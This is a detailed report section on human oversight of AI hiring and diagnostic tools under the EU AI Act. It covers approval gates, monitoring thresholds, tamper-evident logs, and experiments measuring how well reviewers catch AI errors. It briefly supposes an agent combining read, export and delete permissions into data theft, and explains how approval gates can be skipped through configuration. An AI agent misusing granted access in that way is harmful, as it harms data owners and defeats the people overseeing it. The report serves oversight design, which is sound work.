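### Approval gates and prompts

Approval gates hold a proposed action until a person has reviewed it. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* describes one for AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing database records. The developer lists the actions that need review. When the agent proposes one of them, the software saves the agent's progress and pauses. The reviewer can approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback or, if the agent has asked a question, answer it.

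The protection depends heavily on the settings. Developers choose which actions pause for review, which run automatically and which responses reviewers may give. They can add a condition so that only some uses of an action need approval. The software checks this condition again when it resumes. LangChain warns that if the condition no longer holds, the software runs the action and ignores the reviewer's answer, even if it was "reject".

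Suppose an agent sends rejection emails, and the employer has it pause for a recruiter's approval only if the vacancy is still open. A recruiter sees that the screener has misread a CV and refuses to send the email. If the vacancy closed while the recruiter was reading, the email could go out anyway, because the setting no longer requires approval. The fault would lie in that setting, since the recruiter used the button correctly and the button worked. An employer would probably discover this only by testing the approval step under realistic conditions.

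Convenience features can also weaken an approval gate. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the documentation for another agent toolkit, describes an optional "trust" mode. A reviewer who answers "trust" approves the current action and every later use of the same tool in that session. This spares reviewers the tedium of approving many nearly identical requests, but if a recruiter answers "trust" on the first of 200 rejections, the other 199 can go out without a prompt. Developers can exclude chosen tools from this option, and probably should for anything that affects a person's rights.

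Other products add prompts to software that an organisation already uses. WalkMe places a layer over existing applications. This layer can display a short explanation of the AI system, require the user to acknowledge a review step, and offer a one-click way to flag or override the output. It can also route cases to designated reviewers. WalkMe advises customers to keep overrides to three steps or fewer, a sensible and easily tested standard. Customers must first work out where AI influences their decisions. The layer also leaves the underlying AI system unchanged, so it can't show the reasons for a score if the screener doesn't provide any.

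Product documentation cannot establish whether a gate or a prompt makes the recruiter read the CV more carefully, which requires experiments on reviewers.

### Monitoring and explanation tools

Monitoring tools track a system across many cases. According to IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance*, customers can set thresholds for measures such as fairness and accuracy, and receive an alert when a model crosses one. To set a threshold, the customer has to judge how much harm is acceptable. If an employer asks for an alert when women's selection rate falls below 80% of men's, a screening tool that stays at 81% will never trigger one.

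In hiring, accuracy is harder to monitor than fairness because somebody has to supply the right answers. An employer doesn't find out how rejected applicants would have performed in the job. It could treat the recruiter's decisions as the right answers, but a recruiter who accepts every recommendation would make the screener look perfect. To avoid this, the employer needs people to assess a sample of CVs without seeing the screener's recommendations.

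Software can also help decide which cases a person should see. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that risk scores should come with a measure of their uncertainty. A case scored 0.4 with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.85 is a better candidate for human review than one scored 0.4 with a range of 0.35 to 0.45. Selecting cases this way is useful when people can check only a fraction of the outputs, provided the ranges are reliable.

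Explanation tools estimate which parts of the input contributed most to a single output. For a rejected applicant, the tool might list a missing qualification and a short work history. The recruiter can check these against the CV, but explanations can also make reviewers more willing to accept a wrong output.

### What a log can prove

Logs are the main evidence that most of these products produce. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. It does not expressly require a CV screener's log to name the reviewer.

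Some products record more than this minimum. WalkMe recommends logging the user, the time, the tool, the task and whether the person accepted or overrode the output. With such a log, an employer can show that a specific account accepted the tool's rejection of an applicant at 14:02. The employer can also calculate the override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change.

A log of this kind is better evidence of bad oversight than of good oversight. If a recruiter accepts 200 rejections at three seconds each, an investigator can be fairly sure that nobody read the CVs. If the recruiter takes five minutes over each one, they may have read carefully, or they may have been answering emails with the page open. Similarly, a recorded override shows that the recruiter was able to enter a different answer, but not that the recruiter understood the case, that the new answer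 was better, or that the applicant was still in the running.

In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), Phiri, a practitioner, gives the example of a doctor who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may need to show what the doctor saw, the confidence score, the model version, what other information was available and whether the doctor could still intervene. Phiri believes that many organisations can show that an override took place, but far fewer can show all this. However, she offers no figures and has her own framework for such records.

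Royce Priem, replying to Phiri, adds that some of these facts are lost unless the software captures them when the decision is made. Months later, the screener's score may still be in a database, but it may be impossible to tell whether the rejection email had already gone out when the recruiter clicked "reverse". Better software can solve this part of the problem by storing the screen contents, the model version and the status of the decision along with the click.

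The reviewer's understanding is harder to record. Another participant, Mototsugu Shiraki, proposes that reviewers also record what they were deciding, what they were trying to protect, the limits of their authority and the reasons for their judgement. A specific reason, such as "the degree is on page two and the system missed it", would be good evidence that the recruiter had read the CV. But written reasons take time, and a recruiter with hundreds of cases would soon start pasting in a stock phrase. Requiring reasons only for overrides would be worse, because disagreeing with the system would then take more work than accepting its output.

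Companies may also need to show that nobody has altered the log. Sirkkavaara recommends hash-chained logs, in which the software calculates a short digital fingerprint of each entry and includes the previous entry's fingerprint in the calculation. If someone later changes entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used in entry 51, so the edit can be detected. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 50 onwards. To prevent that, the company needs to deposit fingerprints regularly with someone else. Even a perfect chain protects only what the software recorded, whether that was a careful decision or a meaningless click.

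### What software supplies for each duty

The table below compares the abilities in Article 14(4) and the deployer's staffing duties in Article 26(2) with what software could supply if it worked as documented. The ratings follow the wording of the two articles, and some are debatable.

| Duty | What software supplies | What it leaves to people | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a): understand the system and monitor it | Documentation, dashboards, alerts | Understanding the material, choosing thresholds, responding to alerts | Part |
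| 14(4)(b): remain aware of automation bias | Warnings and review prompts | Staying alert during the actual decision | Part |
| 14(4)(c): interpret the output correctly | Clear labels, explanations, uncertainty ranges | Relating the output to the particular case | Part |
| 14(4)(d): disregard, override or reverse an output | The control, and a hold on the decision | Judging when to use it, and handling the case without the system | Part |
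| 14(4)(e): intervene or stop the system safely | A stop function that holds all pending cases | Deciding when to stop | All, for a system that is purely software |
| 26(2): assign a person | Routing of cases to named staff | Finding or hiring that person | Nothing |
| 26(2): competence | A record of qualifications | Knowledge of the job and of the subject matter | Nothing |
| 26(2): training | Courses, practice cases, help on screen | Time to learn, and practice with feedback from experts | Part |
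| 26(2): authority | Access permissions | A mandate to disagree, which managers respect | Nothing |
| 26(2): support | A good interface, a route to a second opinion | Time, enough colleagues, backing from managers | Part |

The stop function gets the highest rating because the duty mainly describes a mechanism. Software can provide an override button too, but Article 14(4)(d) also covers deciding not to use the system in a particular case. The employer then needs somebody who can assess the application from scratch. A small company that dismissed its experienced recruiters after buying the screener may have the button but nobody who can make that assessment.

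Authority deserves its low rating even though every product has permission settings, because authority comes from the employer. A setting can implement the employer's decision to let recruiters reverse rejections, or contradict it if someone configures it wrongly. If a manager questions every reversal, the recruiter will soon stop reversing rejections.

Software helps providers more than deployers, because the deployer's duty under Article 26(2) is about people. Vendors sell to both, and a product that covers most of the provider's duty can leave most of the deployer's unmet.

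### The case for tooling

People still need software to oversee an automated process, because they need a technical way to intervene in it. A recruiter with twenty years' experience, plenty of time and the full backing of management cannot stop a wrong rejection if the screening software emails applicants as soon as it scores them. Spain's AESIA advises in its guide that people should have both the knowledge and the tools to understand a system and, where possible, to question it. A software gate also works the same way at any time, which no one can guarantee of an office rule that someone should check the list before it goes out.

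Such controls are hard to build well. A pause has to survive a server restart, and the software must not lose an action or carry it out twice while it waits. LangChain warns that actions can run twice if a reviewer's answers arrive in an invalid form and someone resubmits them. A small company writing its own gate could easily make this kind of mistake, and might not find it until an applicant received two contradictory emails. More people have the chance to find and fix such faults in a widely used component.

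People also need tools to see patterns. Suppose that 500 of the employer's 10,000 applicants have career breaks, and the screener rejects 460 of them, or 92%. It rejects 7,540 of the other 9,500, or about 79%. A monitoring tool that compares the two rates will show the difference. A recruiter who reads only the rejected CVs will find career breaks in 5.75% of them, compared with 5% of all applications. Hardly any recruiter, however conscientious, would notice that. The tool can make the comparison only if someone thinks to record career breaks, but without it even a suspicious recruiter would have little evidence.

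Records matter for a similar reason. Without them, an employer can only assert that its recruiters check rejections properly, and an applicant who suspects otherwise has nothing to examine. Sirkkavaara calls the equivalent situation for AI agents "governance-by-affidavit". In his example, an agent is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action can look harmless alone, but the three in sequence may amount to theft. A test before launch may miss that combination, but a record of every action can reveal it. Sirkkavaara has an interest in this argument because he promotes an open-source tool for keeping such records, but the example doesn't depend on the tool.

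Remy Wehrung objected in the same discussion that the employer should first explain why the agent has all three permissions, since removing one might be safer than watching for misuse. Sirkkavaara replied that nobody can check that explanation without seeing how the agent used its permissions. Both points are good, so it makes sense to restrict the agent first and then monitor how it uses the permissions it keeps.

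Scale also strengthens the case for software. Sirkkavaara compares agent oversight with fraud detection at banks, where software scores every transaction and staff examine a small fraction. As AI agents take more actions per hour, the realistic alternative to software-assisted oversight will often be no oversight. Wehrung expects organisations to also use AI to check that the conditions for human oversight are in place. That could work for checking that a reviewer had access to a CV, but someone would have to oversee the checking system too.

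Small companies have the most to gain from ready-made tools because they are least able to build their own. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the Act's compliance burden was heavier than expected and that smaller firms needed proportionate treatment and targeted support. Ready-made tools could provide some of that support, but the market does not serve these firms especially well. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, IBM's platform cost $36,000 a year for five use cases and 25 users, and Collibra's cost $170,000. VerifyWise was cheaper, at about $9,600 a year ($799 a month). Three of the ten vendors did not publish a price.

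Yang and colleagues built a cheaper tool of their own, PASTA, which uses a language model to compare a written description of an AI system with five laws and policies. Practitioners needed about half an hour to write the description, and the comparison then takes under two minutes and costs about $3. PASTA's ratings of how seriously a system violated a policy correlated moderately well with those of experts (0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). Like the free checkers, PASTA can identify a missing oversight plan, but it cannot test whether a plan works when reviewers have too much to review.

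If Article 14 applies to a screener, the supplier should provide a working override button, and a small employer should not have to buy a separate product to get one. Additional software makes more sense when the screener is old enough to be exempt from the new rules, or when staff use several applications to make one decision.

The arguments from control, instruments and records support gates, monitors and logs much more strongly than registries and questionnaires. This difference matters when money is short. At an illustrative labour cost of $36 an hour, the annual price of IBM's platform would pay for 1,000 hours of a recruiter's time, or seven and a half minutes for each of the 8,000 rejections. A large company can spread the price over several systems and may well need both the platform and the recruiter's time. A small employer with one screening system would probably catch more wrong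 rejections by paying for the recruiter's time, as long as the system already lets the recruiter reverse them.

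## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

Extra hours of review help applicants only if the recruiter can tell a wrong rejection from a right one. Psychologists measure this kind of skill with signal detection theory, which covers tasks where someone must decide from uncertain evidence whether something, such as a faint tone or a tumour, is present. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight, treating inaccuracies and unfairness in the AI system's output as the errors to detect.

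### Hit rate, false alarm rate and sensitivity

The hit rate (H) is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers catch. The false alarm rate (F) is the share of correct outputs that they overrule. Each is misleading by itself. For example, a recruiter who overrules every rejection an AI system makes has a perfect hit rate on those rejections, but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

Suppose the recruiter in the hiring example has H = 0.60 and F = 0.05. They catch 240 of the 400 wrong rejections and miss 160. They also reverse 380 of the 7,600 correct rejections. In total, they make 620 overrides, and 39% of them are right.

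A measure called sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal distribution (the bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the distribution lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 60% lies below a point 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, so z(0.60) is about 0.25. About 5% lies below a point 1.64 standard deviations under the mean, so z(0.05) is about −1.64. The recruiter's d′ is therefore 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9.

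Suppose each rejected CV gives the recruiter some feeling that the rejection is wrong. The feeling is stronger on average for wrong rejections than for right ones, but it varies from CV to CV, so the two groups overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. At a d′ of 0, the recruiter can't tell the groups apart. A recruiter who reversed one rejection in twenty at random would have a d′ of 0 but would still log about 400 overrides a year.

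The recruiter reverses a rejection once the feeling passes some threshold. The technical name for a tendency to set the threshold high or low is response bias. It is separate from sensitivity, so three recruiters who are equally good at telling right from wrong can produce very different results:

| Recruiter (d′ about 1.9) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Wrong rejections caught | Correct rejections reversed |
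|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 33% | 1% | 132 of 400 | 76 of 7,600 |
| As in the example | 60% | 5% | 240 of 400 | 380 of 7,600 |
| Sceptical | 85% | 20% | 340 of 400 | 1,520 of 7,600 |

Automation bias can make people less sensitive to an AI system's errors or raise their threshold for overriding it. For example, a recruiter who trusts an AI screener may hardly read the CV, or may read it, feel a doubt and defer anyway. Telling recruiters to be more suspicious should help those who defer despite their doubts. Those who hardly read the CV will mostly reverse more of the screener's decisions, both right and wrong, because suspicion without reading adds no information. Gaube and colleagues list obstacles to noticing the relevant cues, including poor interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training.

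To detect unfairness, a reviewer also needs a standard of fairness, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out. Without one, nobody can calculate a hit rate.

Even a fairly skilled reviewer can increase the total number of errors. In the example, the screener alone wrongly rejects 400 people. With the recruiter, 160 of those wrong rejections remain, but there are also 380 wrong reversals, making 540 errors in total. A wrong reversal wastes some interview time, while a wrong rejection deprives an applicant of the chance of a job. Leaving aside the recruiter's wages, the review is worthwhile if a wrong rejection is at least 1.6 times as bad as a wrong reversal, and most people would probably agree that it is.

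### When errors are rare

Now suppose the provider improves the screener until only 0.5% of its rejections are wrong, or 40 out of 8,000. A recruiter with the same hit and false alarm rates catches 24 of them and reverses 398 correct rejections. Fewer than 6% of the overrides are right, and a wrong rejection would have to be about 17 times as bad as a wrong reversal to justify the review. The override rate falls only from 7.8% to 5.3%, although the screener makes a tenth as many errors.

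In practice, the recruiter's rates would probably change too. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A common explanation is that people who rarely find a target need stronger evidence before reporting one. If the recruiter became as deferential as the one in the table's first row, they would catch only 13 of the 40 wrong rejections but would also reverse only 80 correct ones.

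That shift is partly rational, because it cuts total errors from 414 to 107. But the law requires oversight to prevent harm to people, and 27 of the 40 wrongly rejected applicants would still be rejected. A better screener helps applicants overall, but it also makes the recruiter's contribution smaller and harder to justify numerically, unless each remaining error is very serious.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

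Experiments on hiring show how people respond when the advice is biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Raters had earlier judged these four CVs to be of similar quality. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which a participant chose him, because that suggested inattention. They also discarded rounds affected by an error in the simulated recommendations, which left 1,526 rounds.

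Each participant did one round without AI and three with simulated recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked CVs. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Without AI, participants chose a White majority for high-status jobs 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when a severely biased AI favoured White candidates for these jobs, and 9% of the time when it favoured non-White candidates. When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs in 75% of cases, close to the AI's own rate of about 74%. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for these jobs when a severely biased AI favoured non-White candidates.

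These figures are alarming, but the experiment's design makes them hard to apply directly to oversight. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so no single choice was a mistake, and siding with the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. Participants saw only three sets of recommendations, too few to notice a pattern. The researchers hadn't asked them to look for one, and had told them only that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and made decisions more efficient. The experiment supports the claim that people let AI bias through when they have no particular reason to look for it, which is still a serious problem for an employer whose recruiter sees one CV at a time. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings essay about the experiment, goes further than this evidence allows when it concludes that people cannot adequately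 identify and mitigate AI bias.

The experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS cites, comes closer to real oversight because its participants knew about the bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. A "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" model used both and strongly favoured men.

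They then recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, working alone, with the fair AI or with the generic AI. They earned money based on how an applicant they had chosen had performed. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, whereas a group that could recognise discriminatory advice and was willing to reject it should have rejected more of the generic AI's recommendations than of the fair AI's. Without AI, the professionals had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

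Yet Gaudeul and colleagues don't attribute the result to automation bias. Participants often ignored the AI's advice, choosing the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when its grades were two steps apart. Most would have earned more by always following it. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to choose the kinds of applicant they preferred. The professionals intervened often but didn't stop the bias, because their interventions were not aimed at it.

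In the hiring task, the generic AI was right about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%, so participants who rejected discriminatory advice on principle could expect to lose money. The results therefore don't show which participants missed the discrimination and which noticed it but accepted it. Real recruiters can face a similar conflict. In interviews, participants also said they wanted more guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

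Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2023 paper by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions, indicating that people rely on AI selectively, depending on whether it supports what they already believe. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, however, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. This mildly reassuring result suggests that AI advice did not give people an extra excuse to act on their prejudices.

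### Clinicians reading scans with AI

Medical imaging allows a cleaner test, because researchers can often establish the right answer. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and average reading time fell from 14 seconds to about 9.

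Of the 290 errors that clinicians made with AI, 132 (45.5%) were on scans that the AI got wrong and the same clinician had read correctly without it. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to automation bias. The percentage makes the problem seem worse than it was, because clinicians made few errors with AI. Across 8,000 readings, the AI misled clinicians 132 times and corrected them 833 times. Some of the 132 errors may also reflect ordinary inconsistency. In about 0.8% of readings, a clinician who had been wrong alone was right with AI even though the AI's diagnosis was wrong, so clinicians evidently changed their minds about difficult scans for other reasons too.

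In the published breakdown of these readings, the AI was wrong on about 9% of the scans, or roughly 18 of them. Clinicians using the AI still reached the right diagnosis in 67% of readings of those scans, compared with 77% without it, so the AI made them somewhat worse at the scans it got wrong. When the AI was right, they departed from it less than 1% of the time. Overall, clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone.

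An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had much worse results. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale with the help of suggestions. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

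A radiologist who gives the wrong rating when the AI's suggestion is right must have rejected that suggestion, so these figures also approximate the false alarm rates. The hit rates below are minimums because they count only cases that ended in the right answer, and a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category.

| Reviewers | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Approximate d′ |
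|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians reading knee scans | 9% | 67% | 0.7% | 2.9 |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 30% | 46% | 18% | 0.8 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 30% | 25% | 19% | 0.2 |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

By this calculation, the inexperienced radiologists disagreed with the AI about as often when it was right as when it was wrong. An employer whose recruiter performed like this would see an override rate of 20% and might mistake it for vigilance. In the hiring example, the recruiter would correct 80 wrong rejections and reverse 1,520 right ones.

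The mammogram experiment was a harsh test in some ways. It led people to trust a system that then gave them wrong outputs in 30% of cases. Real systems may also gain trust through a long run of correct outputs, but their errors are usually rarer. The rarity effect suggests that radiologists could miss an even larger share of those errors, though each radiologist would encounter fewer.

Clinicians also followed wrong computer advice in other medical studies. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In a randomised study covered by HealthDay (2023), standard AI models improved clinicians' diagnoses of patients with acute respiratory failure, while systematically biased models made them worse. *Black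 Box Warning*, on the use of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have. Later experiments complicate this account. In the medical studies, people often knew that the system could be wrong and had the evidence in front of them. The Joint Research Centre's participants failed even though they ignored much of the advice. Reviewers can therefore perform badly by disagreeing with the AI too little or by disagreeing about the wrong things.

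### What separates good results from bad

The good results seem to come from tasks in which reviewers could have found the right answer without the AI. The clinicians in the knee study were correct on 77% of the scans that the AI got wrong. Although their unaided accuracy was about four percentage points lower than the AI's, they could still catch its errors because they made mistakes on different scans. A reviewer who tends to fail on the same cases as the AI adds much less, however accurate both are.

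Sterz and colleagues describe a paradox in which organisations introduce AI, often because they expect it to outperform human experts, and then appoint those same experts to correct it. The knee study suggests that this can work if the people and the AI have different weaknesses. An employer could check whether its recruiter and its AI screener make different mistakes before relying on the recruiter to supervise the screener.

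The reviewer and the AI may share weaknesses if the reviewer also supplies the AI's input. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a test in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and received live AI advice on whether to order a biopsy. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and the operators' own accuracy did not improve (69.8% before the advice and 69.2% after). Five patients are too few for firm conclusions, but it is plausible that an unskilled operator could give the AI a poor image and then fail to recognise the poor advice that results.

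Expertise helps people catch errors that can be recognised from a single case. In the knee study, orthopaedic clinicians without sports medicine training were much more likely than specialists to change their diagnosis under the AI's influence, for better or worse. But in the CV experiment, earlier hiring experience made no clear difference. This is to be expected if the candidates were equally good, because experience can't reveal a pattern that a single case doesn't contain. The recruiter in the hiring example is therefore better placed to catch an overlooked degree than a slight bias against career breaks.

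*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article about liability for medical AI, notes that high workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system all make automation bias more likely. More favourable evidence comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which compared recruiters searching a CV database, AI matching alone, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. The recruiters were compiling lists rather than checking an AI's decisions, so the study doesn't measure how often people catch an AI's errors. It does show that recruiters working at their own task can contribute something the AI lacks, and that this may be lost when they are rushed.

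People are poor judges of whether an AI has misled them. Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of their clinicians after the test, and all denied that the AI had misled them. Before the test, the researchers had shown the clinicians examples of wrong diagnoses and warned them not to rely on low-confidence outputs. The AI still misled them most often when its confidence was low. An employer therefore learns little by asking a recruiter whether the screener influences them too much. Warnings and training may still be worthwhile, but Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training and confidence scores as inconsistent.

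### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that the evidence does not support the belief that people can do what oversight rules ask of them, and that the rules therefore do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a tool it should never have adopted by pointing to the official who checks its outputs, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the official's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

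In the hiring example, the employer might know that its screener wrongly rejects 400 people a year and keep it because a recruiter reviews the rejections. If the recruiter catches 20% of the errors, 320 people are still wrongly rejected. They may also be less likely to complain, since people tend to trust an AI system more at first if they hear that a human is involved. Without the recruiter, the employer would have to justify the screener by its accuracy alone.

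*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, lends this some support. It concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. But the evidence doesn't show that people are generally unable to oversee AI. The clinicians in the knee study caught most of the AI's errors, and applicants would be better off with a recruiter who caught 60% of wrong rejections than with no recruiter.

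Defenders of the AI Act can add that providers must meet its other requirements as well as the one for oversight, so the Act doesn't treat oversight as a substitute for a good system. This answers Green's objection fairly well on paper, but whether it does in practice depends on whether authorities refuse to accept a reviewer's presence as an excuse for a bad system. Nobody will know whether they do until the high-risk rules apply.

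Green could also reply that "no recruiter at all" is the wrong comparison, since the employer could decline to use the screener. The strongest part of his argument is that institutions should have to justify using an algorithm, and show that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. This still holds despite the good results, because hit rates in the medical experiments ranged from about 20% to 67%, so we can infer almost nothing about how many errors get through just from knowing that a person reviews the outputs.

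## Interface features meant to reduce over-reliance

Many products include features meant to help reviewers catch more of an AI system's errors. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) list several for hiring software, including explanations, confidence scores, deliberate friction and more than one overseer per case. They drew up the list with staff at an Italian bank to help developers follow the AI Act, and left empirical evaluation to future work.

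Experiments on such features have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, looked at whether features helped people follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Seven studies found a positive effect, five found a negative effect, and six found no explicit effect.

A feature can also reduce over-reliance without making decisions more accurate. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, so it falls whenever the hit rate rises, but accuracy also depends on the false alarm rate. Suppose a new prompt raises the recruiter's hit rate from 60% to 70% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%. The recruiter now catches 280 of the 400 wrong rejections instead of 240, but reverses 760 correct ones instead of 380. Total errors rise from 540 to 880. A vendor could truthfully advertise less over-reliance, although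 the recruiter has mainly become more suspicious and is slightly worse at telling wrong rejections from correct ones (d′ falls from 1.9 to 1.8).

### Explanations of outputs

On average, explaining an AI's outputs improves people's performance only slightly. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks where people choose between set options. People did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but only slightly better than with unexplained advice. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

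Language models can write fuller explanations than older methods, which mostly highlight the most influential inputs. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats on 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a text and one or two scans, either without AI or with output from GPT-4, an older model.

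| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

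Step-by-step reasoning gave the best accuracy, 7.2 points above the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column doesn't really support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was also right more often when asked to reason step by step. The advantage remained after statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

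The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%). If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnoses, they should have followed fewer of them when the reasoning was faulty.

The ranked list had the worst side effect. Radiologists who saw it followed wrong advice far more often than the others, even though the list resembles good clinical practice, in which doctors consider several possibilities before settling on one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of conditions not on it. A hiring tool that gives a recruiter five reasons for a rejection could have a similar effect.

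*From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment with language models in which people saw written analyses alongside an AI's recommendation, either all at once or one after another. Neither format significantly changed accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) in either of two kinds of decision task.

The effort of checking could plausibly explain these differences. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people check the AI when the benefit justifies the effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Otherwise, an explanation may just make the output more persuasive, and in some experiments people accepted more wrong advice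 when it came with an explanation.

"No degree found" is a useful explanation for the recruiter, who can quickly check the CV to see if it is wrong, but "weak match on leadership potential" is not, because checking it means assessing the whole application again. The same screener could produce both kinds of explanation, so buyers learn little from a label such as "explainable AI" about whether a product's explanations will help users find errors.

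Explanations may be more useful for deciding which cases to leave to the AI. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could delegate prediction tasks to an AI. Those who had first seen an explanation of its overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and delegated more often and more effectively. Such an explanation could help an employer decide which vacancies suit automatic screening, though that is a different task from reviewing the AI's rejections.

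### Confidence scores

A confidence score is meant to direct the reviewer's attention to doubtful outputs. It can do this only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of outputs scored 90% are right, and likewise for other scores.

Even when a score is calibrated, reviewers who look harder at doubtful outputs may look less hard at the rest. The screener described earlier flags 1,000 of its 8,000 rejections as uncertain, and these include 150 of the 400 errors. A recruiter who catches 60% of errors everywhere finds 240. If the flags raise that rate to 80% on the flagged cases but lower it to 40% on the others, the recruiter finds 120 errors in the first group and 100 in the second. The total is 220, which is 20 fewer than without the flags.

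Also, a low score can prompt reviewers to be careful, but it doesn't help them find the right answer. Cases in which the AI has low confidence are often hard for people too, which may be why low-confidence outputs misled the clinicians in the knee study most often. There is a stronger case for using the scores to choose which outputs people review than for showing the scores to reviewers and expecting them to catch more errors.

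### Warnings and awareness training

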